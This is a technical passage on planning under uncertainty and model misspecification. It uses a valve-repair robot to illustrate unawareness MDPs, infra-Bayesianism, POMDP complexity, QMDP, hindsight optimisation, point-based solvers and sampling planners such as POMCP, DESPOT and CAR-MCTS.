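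How D changes with t depends on the search. Someone feeling for the power button on a new phone becomes more likely to find it as she rules out places, while someone looking for a mathematical proof may become less hopeful with each failure. Halpern and colleagues show that if the sum D(1, 1) + D(1, 2) + D(1, 3) + … grows without limit, the decision-maker can learn to act almost as well as if she had known all the actions from the start. If the sum is finite and no single try is certain to succeed, in general she can't, no matter how long she searches.

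Compare three cases with one action left to find:

| Chance of discovery on try t | Still undiscovered after 9 tries | After 99 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1/4 | 7.5% | Almost 0 |
| 1/(t + 1) | 10% | 1% |
| 1/(t + 1)² | 55% | 50.5% |

In the last case, the chance of never finding the action stays above one half, even if the decision-maker knows that exactly one action is missing and how much it is worth.

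Their algorithm, URMAX, also determines when to stop exploring. With N states and a permitted probability of error δ, it explores in a state until the discovery probabilities of its tries there add up to at least ln(4N/δ), then assumes that there is nothing left to find. For one state and δ = 0.05, this takes 18 tries if the chance of discovery is always 1/4, and 121 if it is 1/(t + 1) on try t.

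The decision-maker still has to supply D, which Halpern and colleagues describe as her subjective probability. This is the same difficulty as putting a probability on "other". They also assume that she can see the current state. The approach works best when the possible actions form a known, finite space, such as the settings of a helicopter's controls. Random search then has a constant chance of success, and D follows from the size of the space. *MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics* (2020) extends the method to continuous movements by dividing them into small steps.

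Other planners get new ideas from an outside source or generate their own. In *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (2019), an expert's advice can introduce variables the agent had never considered. The robot in *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning* (2026) generates hypotheses about missing objects or facts, plans as if they might be true, and then acts to check them. Such a robot might propose that a joint between the valves may leak, then inspect it. The robot gets a model that nobody wrote for it, but only if it can generate the true explanation.

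### What Bayes' rule does when the truth is excluded

Bayes' rule compares the available models only with each other, so it can make the robot nearly certain of a false one. The statistician Robert Berk described the long-run behaviour in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions When the Model Is Incorrect* (1966). Suppose the observations are independent, all come from the same true distribution P, and meet some technical conditions. The belief then concentrates on the models closest to P, where the distance from P to a model Q is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

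D(P, Q) = Σₓ P(x) ln[P(x)/Q(x)]

This is how much worse Q's predictions score than P's on average, when each forecast is scored by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Laskey reaches a matching result for her agent with two models at a time. If none of the models is correct and each model's average score converges, the agent ends with the model that has the highest average score.

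If the joint makes the readings purely random, "A leaks" and "B leaks" are equally close to the truth. The robot's belief then keeps swinging between near-certainty about A and near-certainty about B, and the robot acts the first time it swings far enough. If the crack is slightly nearer to A, so that 55% of the readings point to A, "A leaks" is closer to the truth, at a distance of 0.255 compared with 0.428 for "B leaks". After 100 readings, A leads by ten readings on average. At that lead, the robot puts the probability that it is wrong about A at about 3 in 100 million.

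The closest model can also lead to a worse action than one further from the truth. Suppose the list includes a third model, in which the joint leaks and the sensor names A 20% of the time. This model is right about the leak but wrong about the sensor. Its distance from the truth is 0.297, which is further than the "A leaks" model, so the belief still concentrates on "A leaks" and the robot closes a sound valve. Under the third model, the robot would have left. Bayes' rule favours the model that best predicts the readings, regardless of how much harm each model's errors do.

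Berk's theorem is also easier to apply to a passive observer than to a planner. A planner's actions affect what it sees next, so the observations may not all come from the same distribution. The planner may also settle on an action that never produces evidence against its model.

### Infra-Bayesianism

In a series of online essays that began in August 2020, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel proposed infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and decision-making for agents whose hypotheses can't describe the whole world. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe some things and leave the rest open, whereas an ordinary Bayesian hypothesis has to give a probability to everything the agent might observe.

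The theory builds on credal sets, which are closed, convex sets of probability distributions. Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) introduces them through a well-known puzzle about an urn that holds red and black balls in unknown proportions. One bet pays 100 if a ball drawn from the urn is red, and another pays 100 if it is black. A Bayesian with no reason to favour either colour should pay up to 50 for each bet, the same as if the urn were known to be half red. Many people offer less when the proportions are unknown. An agent will pay up to 40 for either bet if its credal set allows any probability of red from 0.4 to 0.6 and it judges each bet by the least favourable distribution.

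Within one hypothesis, infra-Bayesianism is worst-case planning over a stated set. It also has a prior over such hypotheses, a way to update them, and results about what an agent can learn.

The valve robot could have three hypotheses: A leaks, B leaks, or "something else". Under "something else", it assumes only that leaving is worth 0 and closing a valve loses at most 20, so the modeller doesn't have to guess how the sensor behaves. The robot judges each plan by its worst result under this hypothesis. There is then no limit to how much the lead-of-two plan can lose, because the readings might alternate forever. If the robot leaves when the readings reach two each, it can lose at most 24, and this plan is better than leaving at once if "something else" has a weight below 20%. The corresponding limit was 25% when the joint was known to give random readings. The modeller still has to choose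 a weight for "something else" and a bound on its losses.

Updating is harder with sets of distributions, because the obvious method can make an agent abandon its own plan. Suppose an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions, and someone draws one. If it is yellow, the agent wins 1. If it isn't, the agent is told so and wins 1 by correctly guessing whether it is red or black. Planning to guess black wins with probability exactly 60/90, because it covers all the black and yellow balls. Planning to guess red could win with probability as low as 30/90. An agent that maximizes its worst-case chance of winning therefore plans to guess black.

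After hearing that the ball isn't yellow, the agent could update every distribution separately by Bayes' rule. The probability of red is then at least one third, but the probability of black could be 0, so the agent would switch to red. Kosoy and Appel's rule prevents this by storing with each distribution both the probability it assigned to what happened and the expected reward from the cases that have now been ruled out. Under a distribution with no black balls, yellow was very likely, and the agent would have won if the ball had been yellow. When the agent includes that expected reward, guessing black is still worth 60/90, so it keeps to its plan.

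The theory's main guarantees concern regret over many rounds, which is the difference between what the agent earns and what the best policy could guarantee under the true hypothesis. A hypothesis counts as true if the world's behaviour stays within its set, even if the hypothesis leaves most of that behaviour undescribed. For certain classes of hypotheses, Kosoy proves bounds under which the average regret per round shrinks to zero. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) extends such results to problems with several steps. In one class from that paper, each hypothesis predicts what follows only one recommended action in each state and allows anything to happen after the others.

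For a robot that repairs many machines with cracked joints, the true hypothesis is "something else", which guarantees 0 per job. If a bound of this kind applies and the robot sees its rewards, it can't keep losing 24 per job indefinitely. An ordinary Bayesian robot that considers only "A leaks" and "B leaks" doesn't have this protection.

But the guarantee is only as strong as the payoff that the true hypothesis ensures. If "something else" is true and ensures only 0, the robot may never learn to repair the joint. The guarantee also allows losses while the robot is learning, so it offers little protection if the first mistake floods the building. And the real world must still fit one of the hypotheses. Vague hypotheses make this much easier, but a hypothesis that limits the loss to 20 is still false if closing a valve could burst a pipe and lose 500.

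The practical evidence is also at an early stage. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) claims an advantage in worst-case robustness, the setting the theory is designed for. An agent that learns from few rounds may still need too much computation in each round. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) addresses this problem for the simplest case, where the agent makes one choice per round.

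## Assumptions that make the problem small enough to solve

Nearly every repair to the valve robot's model has made it bigger. The model began with two states. If the leak can be at A, B or the joint, the arm free or blocked, the handle normal or stiff, and the sensor good or bad, there are 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 states. The number of possible plans grows much faster. With four actions and two possible observations, a five-step plan must specify an action at 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 points, so there are 4³¹, or about 4.6 × 10¹⁸, possible plans.

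Good algorithms avoid checking most of these plans, but results from complexity theory suggest that no algorithm can be fast on every problem. Planners therefore rely on simplifying assumptions.

### What the complexity results say

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that planning for a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete if the planner sees only part of the state. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem (with its square, for example), however long it takes. A problem in PSPACE is complete if a computer can efficiently translate every other problem in the class into it. A fast general method for POMDPs would therefore solve everything in PSPACE quickly, including the NP-complete problems. Most computer scientists think this is impossible,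 but nobody has proved it.

The difficulty depends on what the planner can see. A planner that sees the whole state can find the best policy in polynomial time. Planning with no observations is NP-complete, which is hard but probably easier than planning with partial observations. A ten-step plan without observations is a list of ten actions, while one that reacts to one of two observations at each step has 1,023 decision points. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also found that even after unlimited preparation, a robot with partial observations would probably need too much time or memory to carry out the best policy.

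Restricting the planner to simple policies helps somewhat. According to *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies*, finding the best policy with a short description is complete for NP^PP, a class between NP and PSPACE.

Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003), in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, proved that planning for jobs without a fixed time limit is undecidable. No algorithm can correctly determine in every case whether any policy has a value above a given threshold, even with unlimited time and memory. Their proof starts from probabilistic automata, which are machines that read a string of letters and move at random between states. No algorithm can always tell whether some string makes such a machine accept with more than a given probability. If each letter is an action, the string is a plan for a robot without sensors, so an algorithm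 that solved the planning problem would also solve the automaton problem.

Limiting a policy's memory can make an undecidable question decidable. In *POMDPs under Probabilistic Semantics*, Chatterjee and Chmelík ask whether a policy can be certain to achieve the highest possible long-run average reward. This is undecidable for policies with unlimited memory, but an algorithm that may take exponential time can answer it for policies with finite memory.

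These results describe the worst case, and many particular problems are easy. The valve robot has no limit on its readings, yet two short equations gave its best plan. Undecidability also concerns exact comparison with a threshold. If the planner discounts later rewards, it can get arbitrarily close to the best value by ignoring everything after a sufficiently late step. With γ = 0.95 and rewards between 0 and 1, all the rewards after step 104 have a total discounted value of less than 0.1.

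But approximation isn't always easy. Planning 104 steps ahead is itself a finite-horizon problem, and Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk showed in 2001 that, for several kinds of POMDP, there are unlikely to be fast algorithms guaranteed to come close to the best policy. A planner that is fast in practice must exploit a special feature of its problem or give up some guarantee.

### The Markov assumption

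The Markov assumption, that the present state and action are enough to predict the next state, lets the planner keep a belief instead of a full history. If the hazard is constant, for example, the planner doesn't need to track how long the job has been running.

Boutilier and colleagues point out that the Markov property belongs to the model, not to the system it describes. The modeller can restore it by adding the relevant history to the state, as with the valve's corrosion. But she needs to know what to include, and the larger state makes planning harder.

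Suppose a smear on the valve robot's lens makes half of all readings after the first repeat the previous one, and the robot's model leaves this out. Each reading is still right 85% of the time. Because the model treats the readings as independent, the robot still closes a valve when one valve leads by two readings, and it still calculates a belief of 0.970 that it has chosen correctly. It is right only 88.6% of the time, and the job is worth 4.28 instead of 6.41. Closing a valve after a single reading would have been better, since that is still worth 4.50.

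The error would show up in the robot's records, where two successive readings agree 87% of the time instead of the 74.5% expected under the model. The modeller can fix the model by adding to the state whether the last reading was right, which doubles the number of states from two to four. If the errors of the last ten readings all mattered separately, she would need 2 × 2¹⁰ = 2,048 states.

### Variables that change independently

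Most states consist of several variables. In Boutilier and colleagues' office robot example, the robot can be in five locations, the lab has five levels of tidiness, and four more variables, such as whether the robot has coffee, are true or false. This gives 5 × 5 × 2⁴ = 400 states, so a full table of transition probabilities for one action has 400² = 160,000 entries.

If the robot keeps moving in one direction, each variable's next value depends only on its own current value. The model then needs two tables of 5 × 5 entries and four of 2 × 2, or 66 entries in total. The model can stay small even when some variables affect each other. If the robot also delivers coffee on reaching the office, its location affects whether it still has the coffee, but the model needs only 118 entries.

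These models give wrong probabilities if the modeller omits a dependency between variables. In another version, the robot has a 30% chance of spilling its coffee as it leaves the hallway, and if it loses the coffee, it has a 50% chance of losing the mail as well, so it loses both 15% of the time. A model that treated the two losses as independent would multiply 0.30 by 0.15, the overall chance of losing the mail, and get 4.5%. Boutilier and colleagues avoid this error by making the probability table for the mail depend on what has just happened to the coffee.

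A compact model is easier to write down and store, but the best policy may still be hard to find because the model still has all 400 states. *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems* notes that for some very compact descriptions, no algorithm can compute the best policy in polynomial time.

A planner can also simplify its belief by keeping a separate belief about each variable. This takes only 12 numbers, whereas a belief over all 400 states takes 399, but it can discard information even when the variables change independently. *A Probabilistic Model of Action for Least-Commitment Planning with Information Gathering* (Draper, Hanks and Weld, 1994) describes a robot that should ship good widgets and reject flawed ones. Initially 30% of the widgets are flawed, and exactly those widgets have a visible blemish. An inspection detects a blemish 90% of the time and never reports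 one that isn't there. If the robot inspects first, it makes the right choice 97% of the time.

If the robot kept separate beliefs about flaws and blemishes, it would learn nothing about flaws from finding a blemish. It would ship every widget and be right only 70% of the time. Painting covers the blemish but leaves the flaw, so the robot has to inspect the widget before painting it.

Separate beliefs are safer if the effects of past states fade quickly. In 1998, Xavier Boyen and Daphne Koller proved that the errors from splitting up a belief this way stay bounded if the process has enough randomness, because each random change also weakens the effect of earlier errors. The widgets have no such randomness, since a flawed widget stays flawed.

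### Whatever the description omits stays the same

Even with separate variables, a modeller would have to state that fetching coffee doesn't move the mail, tidy the lab or change anything else. Computer scientists call this the frame problem. STRIPS and many later planners avoid it by assuming that an action changes only what its description mentions.

The office robot has seven actions and six variables, so a complete account needs 42 statements, one for the effect of each action on each variable. Only nine of these describe a change. The modeller can leave out the other 33 by assuming that an action leaves a variable unchanged unless the model says otherwise.

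The default works less well if the world changes by itself. In the office, mail may arrive, someone may ask for coffee, and the lab may become untidy, whatever the robot does. If the modeller writes out every outcome of an action, three such events can turn one outcome into as many as eight. She can avoid this by describing the events separately from the action, but then she has to say how their effects combine. Boutilier and colleagues give the example of a table with a glass of water on it. The water spills if the robot lifts one side of the table or someone else lifts the other, but not if both lift at once. Applying the two effects one after the other would wrongly predict a spill.

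The assumption can also fail because an action has an unlisted effect, such as when wiping the lens reopens a valve. The failure can be obvious if the model gives zero probability to the valve being open and the robot's sensor never errs. When the sensor detects the open valve, Bayes' rule requires dividing by zero, and the robot has no valid belief. With a noisy sensor, the failure is much harder to see, because the robot can treat every reading that contradicts the model as a sensor error.

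### Leaving out unlikely branches

A planner can also save work by preparing for most of what might happen instead of all of it. *Epsilon-Safe Planning* (Goldman and Boddy, 1994) lets the user choose a permitted probability of failure, ε. The planner builds a branching plan and adds up the probabilities of the branches that reach the goal. It works on the most probable unfinished branch first and stops when the total is at least 1 − ε. Engineers of risky systems also often set a maximum failure rate, because they can't or don't want to put a value on every outcome.

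The simple version of this planner multiplies probabilities along each branch, as if the outcomes were independent. Goldman and Boddy show the danger with a skier who can drive to either of two resorts. There is a 10% chance of a blizzard. Each road is clear 10% of the time in a blizzard and 99.9% of the time otherwise, so the first road is clear with a probability of 90.9%. If the skier plans to try the second road when the first is closed, the planner calculates a 99.2% chance of reaching a resort. Assuming the roads are independent once the weather is known, the actual chance is 91.9%, because a closed first road almost always means there is a blizzard, which probably closes the second road too.

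| | Independent roads | Roads that share the weather |
|---|---|---|
| First road clear | 90.9% | 90.9% |
| First road closed, second clear | 8.3% | 1.0% |
| Chance of skiing | 99.2% | 91.9% |

With ε = 0.05, a planner that assumes independence would stop here, although the plan fails more often than allowed. Once the first road is closed, a blizzard is nearly certain and the second road is clear only 11% of the time, so the backup usually fails. Goldman and Boddy propose a second version of the planner that builds a small probability model alongside the plan. This version could then choose to listen to the radio first, or to fly to Switzerland if the first road is closed. They were still implementing the planner when they published, so they report no tests of its speed.

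An ε-safe planner also ignores cost. If the valve robot's goal is to close the leaking valve, ε = 0.2 allows it to stop at a lead of one, ε = 0.05 requires a lead of two, and ε = 0.01 requires a lead of three. These plans are worth 4.50, 6.41 and 5.60, respectively. To get the best plan, the user would have to choose ε = 0.05 without knowing which plan is best.

Luis Pineda and Shlomo Zilberstein instead limit the number of things that can go wrong. In *Planning Under Uncertainty Using Reduced Models* (2014), they divide the outcomes of each action into ordinary ones and exceptions. The planner keeps a count of past exceptions in each state and assumes that no more will occur once the count reaches k. If each action has only one ordinary outcome, nothing after that point is uncertain, and the planner can find the rest of the plan with a simple path search. During execution, it usually makes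 a new plan before the count reaches k.

A job of ten steps, each with one possible exception, has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns of exceptions. If exceptions are independent and each step has a 10% chance of one, allowing only a few exceptions covers most runs. The last column of the table uses the same average rate, but one job in ten has an exception rate of 55% and the others have a rate of 5%.

| Exceptions allowed | Patterns to plan for | Runs covered, independent exceptions | Runs covered, clustered exceptions |
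|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 35% | 54% |
| 1 | 11 | 74% | 82% |
| 2 | 56 | 93% | 89% |
| 3 | 176 | 99% | 91% |

Raising k from one to three helps much less when exceptions are clustered, because most of the uncovered runs contain many exceptions. If a robot exceeds its limit of k exceptions far more often than its model predicts, the exceptions are probably clustered.

A small share of uncovered runs can also matter if each one loses a lot. If two exceptions cover 93% of runs but each uncovered run loses 100, the planner overlooks an expected loss of 7, which may be enough to make the job a bad idea. Before setting k, the modeller should therefore check how much the worst uncovered runs would lose, as well as how likely they are.

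### Pretending that the state will be known

Partial observability makes planning hard, so one shortcut is to assume that it will soon end. The QMDP method, which Michael Littman, Anthony Cassandra and Leslie Kaelbling described in 1995, begins by solving the problem as if the state were always visible. This gives a value Q(s, a) for taking action a in state s and then acting with full knowledge. The planner averages those values over its current belief and picks

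a = argmaxₐ Σₛ b(s) Q(s, a)

The planner accounts for uncertainty about the current state but treats the state as known exactly after the next step. For the office robot, the most computationally demanding part of the calculation therefore uses only the 400 states rather than the infinitely many possible beliefs about them.

In the valve problem, a robot that knew which valve leaked would close it and get 10. QMDP therefore assigns a reading the value −1 + 10 = 9, whatever the belief. The robot closes A only when 30p − 20 exceeds 9, which requires a belief above 0.967. At a lead of two the belief is 0.970, so QMDP happens to find the best plan.

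If the robot can also "wait", an action with zero reward and no effect, QMDP values waiting at 0 + 10 = 10 because it assumes the robot will know which valve leaks afterwards. This exceeds the value of taking a reading, and the value of closing a valve whenever the robot is uncertain which one leaks. The robot therefore waits, learns nothing, repeats the calculation and waits forever, earning 0 instead of 6.41. With a penalty of 0.5 per wait, QMDP still values waiting at 9.5, so the robot keeps waiting and its losses grow without limit.

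This failure is easy to recognise because the belief never changes while the robot keeps predicting a reward that doesn't arrive. It occurs when the robot has to take a particular action to get information. QMDP works much better when information arrives regardless of what the planner does. The ACAS X collision-avoidance logic averages stored values over its belief in a similar way, and its sensors track the other aircraft whichever advisory it gives.

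A cruder shortcut is to replace every uncertain result with the most probable one, which turns the problem into ordinary path-finding. If the planner also replaces its belief with the most likely state, it closes the valve without taking a reading as soon as A seems even slightly more likely than B. The method is fast, and it can work well when mistakes do little harm and the planner can replan after each surprise. But it treats a handle that turns 80% of the time as one that always turns, and it leaves unlikely disasters out of the plan.

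Hindsight optimisation takes unlikely outcomes into account by sampling them. McKenney and Ruml (2023), in *Goal-driven Autonomy Without GDA*, describe the procedure:

1. Draw a number of possible states from the current belief, each with a random seed that fixes how later chance events will turn out.
2. For each available action, apply it in all the sampled worlds.
3. In each world, find the best continuation with a planner that knows the true state and everything that will happen.
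4. Average the results for each action, and take the action with the best average.

Each of these searches involves no uncertainty, so it is much simpler than planning for all the worlds together. But the assumption is even more optimistic than QMDP's, because the planner's later choices use knowledge of both the hidden state and future random outcomes.

Two more choices show the differences. In one, the robot can go to a room where one of two circuit breakers is about to trip. It must choose which breaker to hold before the trip happens, and it gains 10 if it is right and loses 10 if it is wrong. The left breaker trips 60% of the time. In the other, the robot can take a shortcut that gains 10 with 90% probability and loses 100 otherwise.

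| Choice | True value | QMDP | Most likely outcome | Hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait once for free, with a belief of 0.85 that A leaks | 7.41 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Go to the room with the breakers | 2 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Take the shortcut | −1 | −1 | 10 | −1 |

If the robot could have a guaranteed reward of 4 instead, it should refuse both the breaker room and the shortcut. With QMDP, it refuses both. With hindsight optimisation, it refuses the shortcut but goes to the breaker room, because the method plans for each sampled future as if the robot already knew which breaker would trip. If the robot plans on the most likely outcome, it accepts both.

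McKenney and Ruml tested hindsight optimisation in a simulated naval game on a 7×7 grid, where a ship protects four cargo ships from one to three hidden submarines. With 30 sampled worlds and a five-step horizon, the planner had a lower average cost over 200 random maps than ships that followed fixed patrols or reacted to attacks, even though its model of the submarines was wrong. Only a planner that could see the submarines did better. The ship also began to patrol without being told to.

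The game suits the method because the ship's sonar works automatically at every step, so the planner never has to choose between acting and looking. A version that never updated its belief also did much better than the patrols, which suggests that much of the benefit came from simulating attacks in advance.

### Solving for a selection of beliefs

Point-based solvers save computation by calculating good plans only for selected beliefs and using those plans for other beliefs too. They don't assume that the state will become visible. Joelle Pineau, Geoffrey Gordon and Sebastian Thrun introduced one such method, point-based value iteration (PBVI), in 2003.

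PBVI relies on a plan's value being a weighted average of its values in each state. For the valve robot, each plan is described by a pair of numbers, its value if A leaks and its value if B leaks. Leaving is (0, 0), closing A is (10, −20) and closing B is (−20, 10). If the robot believes that A leaks with probability p, a plan with the pair (x, y) is worth px + (1 − p)y. An exact solver may have to keep a huge number of these pairs, because it combines every action with every possible choice of a later plan for each observation. PBVI keeps at most one pair for each selected belief.

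Suppose the selected beliefs are 0.5, 0.85 and 0.15, and the robot begins with only the three plans above:

1. At a belief of 0.5, consider taking a reading. If it names A, the best known plan is to close A, and if it names B, to close B. The new plan is worth −1 + 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 20 = 4.5 whichever valve leaks, so its pair is (4.5, 4.5).
2. At 0.85, consider another reading. If it names A, close A. If it names B, the belief returns to 0.5, where the plan just found is best. The result is (8.175, −0.175), which is worth 6.92 at this belief. Closing immediately is worth 5.5.
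3. Do the same at 0.15, where the result is the mirror image, (−0.175, 8.175).
4. Return to 0.5. A reading now leads to one of the improved plans, and the value rises to 5.92.

Repeating these steps raises the value at 0.5 to 6.29, then to 6.38, approaching the exact value of 6.41. Three beliefs are enough because the best plan reaches only those three and the two at which it closes a valve.

A poor selection of beliefs can keep the solver from finding a better plan. If the only selected belief is 0.5, PBVI never improves on the plan worth 4.50, because it never computes what to do with a lead of one. PBVI therefore adds beliefs as it runs, choosing ones the robot could reach that are far from those already selected. In solvers that also keep an upper limit, such as HSVI, a wide gap between the limits shows that the search isn't finished.

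Pineau and colleagues prove that PBVI's error is at most

wδ/(1 − γ)²

where w is the range of rewards at each step and δ is the greatest distance from any reachable belief to the nearest selected one. (The distance between two beliefs is the sum of the differences in their probabilities.) The formula shows that adding the right beliefs reduces the error, but it is rarely useful as a number. At γ = 0.95, an error of 0.1w requires every reachable belief to be within 0.00025 of a selected one.

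The largest test of PBVI, Tag, has 870 states. A robot chases a fleeing opponent that it can see only when both are in the same square. PBVI caught the opponent in 59% of runs, compared with 17% for QMDP, but needed about 50 hours of computation. A later solver, SARSOP, concentrates on beliefs that good policies are likely to reach. In results reported in 2008, it did better on Tag within seconds and also solved a version of RockSample with 12,545 states.

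### Searching from the present belief

A solver such as PBVI computes a policy before the job starts. A sampling planner instead chooses only the next action before each move, by simulating possible futures from the current belief, so it can skip most states the robot will never reach.

POMCP, which David Silver and Joel Veness published in 2010, represents the belief as a collection of sampled states and stores its results in a tree of histories. It works as follows:

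1. Pick a state at random from the collection.
2. Starting from that state, simulate actions and observations down the tree. At each history, choose the action with the highest score, which is its average result so far plus a bonus for actions that the planner has tried less often.
3. On reaching a history that isn't in the tree, add it and finish the simulation with a simple policy, such as random actions.
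4. Use the total reward to update the averages along the path, and start again.
5. When time runs out, take the action with the best average. After the real observation arrives, keep the matching part of the tree and the simulated states that produced the same observation.

The score in the second step is

V(h, a) + c √(ln N(h) / N(h, a))

where V(h, a) is the average result of action a after history h, N(h) counts the visits to that history, N(h, a) counts how often the planner chose a there, and c controls how much it explores. Suppose c is 10 and the valve robot has run 100 simulations from its starting belief. It has tried reading 90 times, with an average of 5, and leaving 10 times, with an average of 0. Reading then scores 7.26 and leaving 6.79, so the next simulation starts with a reading. If it had tried leaving only five times and reading 95 times, leaving would score 9.60 against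 7.20, and the planner would try it again.

Each POMCP simulation uses a known state, as in hindsight optimisation, but POMCP chooses actions based on the history. Simulations with the same readings share averages, whether A or B leaks in them. POMCP therefore can't plan to use knowledge that the robot won't have, and it can account for the fact that waiting gives the robot no new information.

Silver and Veness prove that POMCP's values approach the best possible values as the number of simulations grows, if the belief is correct. The proof doesn't establish how good an action will be after a fixed number of simulations. They tested POMCP on a version of the game Battleship with about 10¹⁸ states and a partially observable version of Pac-Man with about 10⁵⁶. These figures aren't directly comparable with PBVI's 870 states, because POMCP doesn't have to find a good action for every reachable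 belief.

Adhiraj Somani, Nan Ye, David Hsu and Wee Sun Lee introduced DESPOT in 2013. It samples a fixed set of futures at the start and searches only the histories that occur in them. With four actions, ten possible observations and ten steps, a full tree has about 10¹⁶ endings. With 500 sampled futures, there are at most 524 million, and the planner explores only some of these. Its guarantee holds with high probability and is stronger if a good policy with a short description exists.

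A small sample creates the same problem as hindsight optimisation. If only one sampled future matches the observations so far, the planner treats that future as certain and can choose a plan that relies on its lucky outcomes. DESPOT can reduce this problem by penalising large policies, which makes it less likely to choose a plan that overfits the sample.

Sampling planners can also miss rare events. An accident with a probability of 1 in 1,000 is absent from a sample of 500 futures 61% of the time, and the planner then plans as if the accident were impossible, however bad it would be. In POMCP, a rare observation may match none of the simulated states, which leaves the planner without a belief until it draws new ones. That failure exposes the gap in the sample, whereas a rare loss missing from the sample goes undetected until it happens.

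### Keeping track of what the search has missed

A planner can allow for rare events if it tracks how much probability its sample has left out. *Scalable Robust MCTS with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees* (Massas and Indelman, 2026) does this for problems in which the planner can observe the state but its model is uncertain. Its planner, CAR-MCTS, keeps the original probabilities of the outcomes it has sampled, even though they add up to less than 1. The remainder is the probability of outcomes that aren't yet in the tree.

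Suppose a job has four steps, each with a reward between −1 and 1. The sampled tree covers 100% of the probability at the first step, then 98%, 95% and 90%. The missing probabilities add up to 0.02 + 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.17. Outcomes outside the tree can therefore change the plan's value by at most 0.17, and this limit is certain rather than just highly probable. If the tree gives a value of 2.40, the true value under that model is between 2.23 and 2.57.

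With a set of models, the planner bounds a policy's value using its worst value within the sampled tree and the largest probability that any allowed model leaves outside the tree. These bounds hold for a given policy with any model set. To bound the value of the best policy, Massas and Indelman also need to assume rectangularity, which means that the probabilities at each point can vary independently. CAR-MCTS can then discard an action if its upper bound is below another action's lower bound. It stops early if one action's lower bound is above the upper bounds of all the others.

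In a test where the number of states grew from 100 to over a million, CAR-MCTS's time per decision stayed at 5 to 6 milliseconds, while that of another robust planner, Robust Power UCT, rose from 2.1 milliseconds to 11.6 seconds. The test kept the number of simulations fixed, so it doesn't show that CAR-MCTS's limits stay narrow as the number of states grows. When an action can lead to any of a million states, a small sample may leave out most of the probability.

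Massas and Indelman also tested the planner on a slippery 16×16 grid with holes. The true chance of slipping was 5%, but the planners' models used higher values. When looking 11 steps ahead, CAR-MCTS stayed close to the maximum reward even with a modeled chance of 50%, while an ordinary sampling planner did much worse. At 60%, CAR-MCTS became too cautious and its results fell as well. In these tests, Massas and Indelman adjusted the size of the model set to match the model's error, which a robot in an unfamiliar building wouldn't know.

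The guarantees of PBVI, POMCP and DESPOT assume that the planner's model is correct. Massas and Indelman note that earlier methods with deterministic bounds for POMDPs do too. A proof that the valve robot's best plan is worth 6.41 doesn't apply if the robot's sensor is worse than modeled. CAR-MCTS allows for a wrong model, but only if the true model is among its candidates. It also requires a fully observable state, so its guarantee doesn't cover the robot when the leak is hidden and the sensor's accuracy is uncertain.

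| Simplification | What it assumes | What it saves | When it fails | How the failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markov state | The present state is enough to predict what follows | Keeping whole histories | An omitted past event still matters | Successive readings agree more or less often than predicted |
| Independent variables | Each variable depends on only a few others | 66 entries instead of 160,000 for the office robot | Variables share a cause that the model omits | Failures occur together |
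| No change by default | An action changes only what its description lists | 33 of 42 statements for the office robot | Actions have unlisted effects, or outside events interfere | The robot observes something the model calls impossible |
| Epsilon-safe planning | A success rate of 1 − ε is good enough | Planning the remaining branches | Outcomes are dependent, or costs matter | The plan succeeds less often than promised, or costs too much |
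| At most k exceptions | Few things go wrong in one run | 968 of 1,024 patterns for ten steps and k = 2 | Exceptions cluster, or uncovered runs are very costly | The robot keeps running out of allowed exceptions |
| QMDP | The state will be known after the next step | Planning over beliefs | Information requires a special action | The robot delays while its belief stays the same |
| Most likely outcome | The most probable result always occurs | All branching | An unlikely result is costly | Frequent surprises and occasional large losses |
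| Hindsight optimisation | Later choices can use knowledge of the hidden state and future luck | Planning for all sampled worlds together | The robot must choose before it learns | Results fall short of the predicted value |
| Point-based solver | Plans for selected beliefs suit the others | Calculating plans for every belief | The selection omits an important belief | The upper and lower limits stay far apart |
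| Sampling planner | The sampled futures represent the rest | Searching most of the tree | A rare event has a large effect | No sampled state fits an observation, or an unforeseen loss occurs |
| CAR-MCTS | The state is visible and the true model is in the set | Listing all states and outcomes | Too much probability is unsampled, or the true model is outside the set | Wide limits in the first case; rewards outside the limits, on average, in the second |

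## Running the plan: noticing errors, replanning and testing

A plan that rests on simplifying assumptions will sometimes meet a situation it doesn't fit. The robot can limit the damage by checking, as it goes, whether events match the model's predictions. Each step of execution then has five parts:

1. Take the action that the plan gives for the current belief.
2. Observe the result.
3. Update the belief by Bayes' rule.
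4. Compare the observation with what the model predicted.
5. Continue, repair part of the plan, replan from the current belief, or stop somewhere safe.

The comparison takes almost no extra computation, because the probability of the observation, Pr(o | a, b), is already the denominator in Bayes' rule. Deciding when an observation should make the robot distrust its model is harder. Suppose the valve robot takes 20 readings and three are wrong, the average for a sensor with 85% accuracy. The probability of that exact sequence is only about 1 in 4,700. Almost every long sequence of readings is improbable, so a low probability by itself is not evidence that the model is wrong.

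An unwelcome observation doesn't always require a new plan either, because the plan may already cover it. For example, the lead-of-two plan has the robot take another reading if two readings conflict. The robot needs to replan if the plan has no branch for what happened, or if the evidence suggests that the model behind the plan is wrong.

### Checking a model against its own predictions

*Bayesian Meta-Reasoning* (Laskey, 1992) gives a useful test of a model, which compares how surprising the observations are with how surprising they should be if the model is correct. Each observation falls into one of several categories, and the model assigns category k the probability pₖ. An observation in category k scores ln pₖ, which is close to zero when pₖ is near 1 and strongly negative when pₖ is near 0.

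If the true probabilities are πₖ, the average score over many observations approaches Σₖ πₖ ln pₖ. For a correct model πₖ equals pₖ, so the average should approach

μ = Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ

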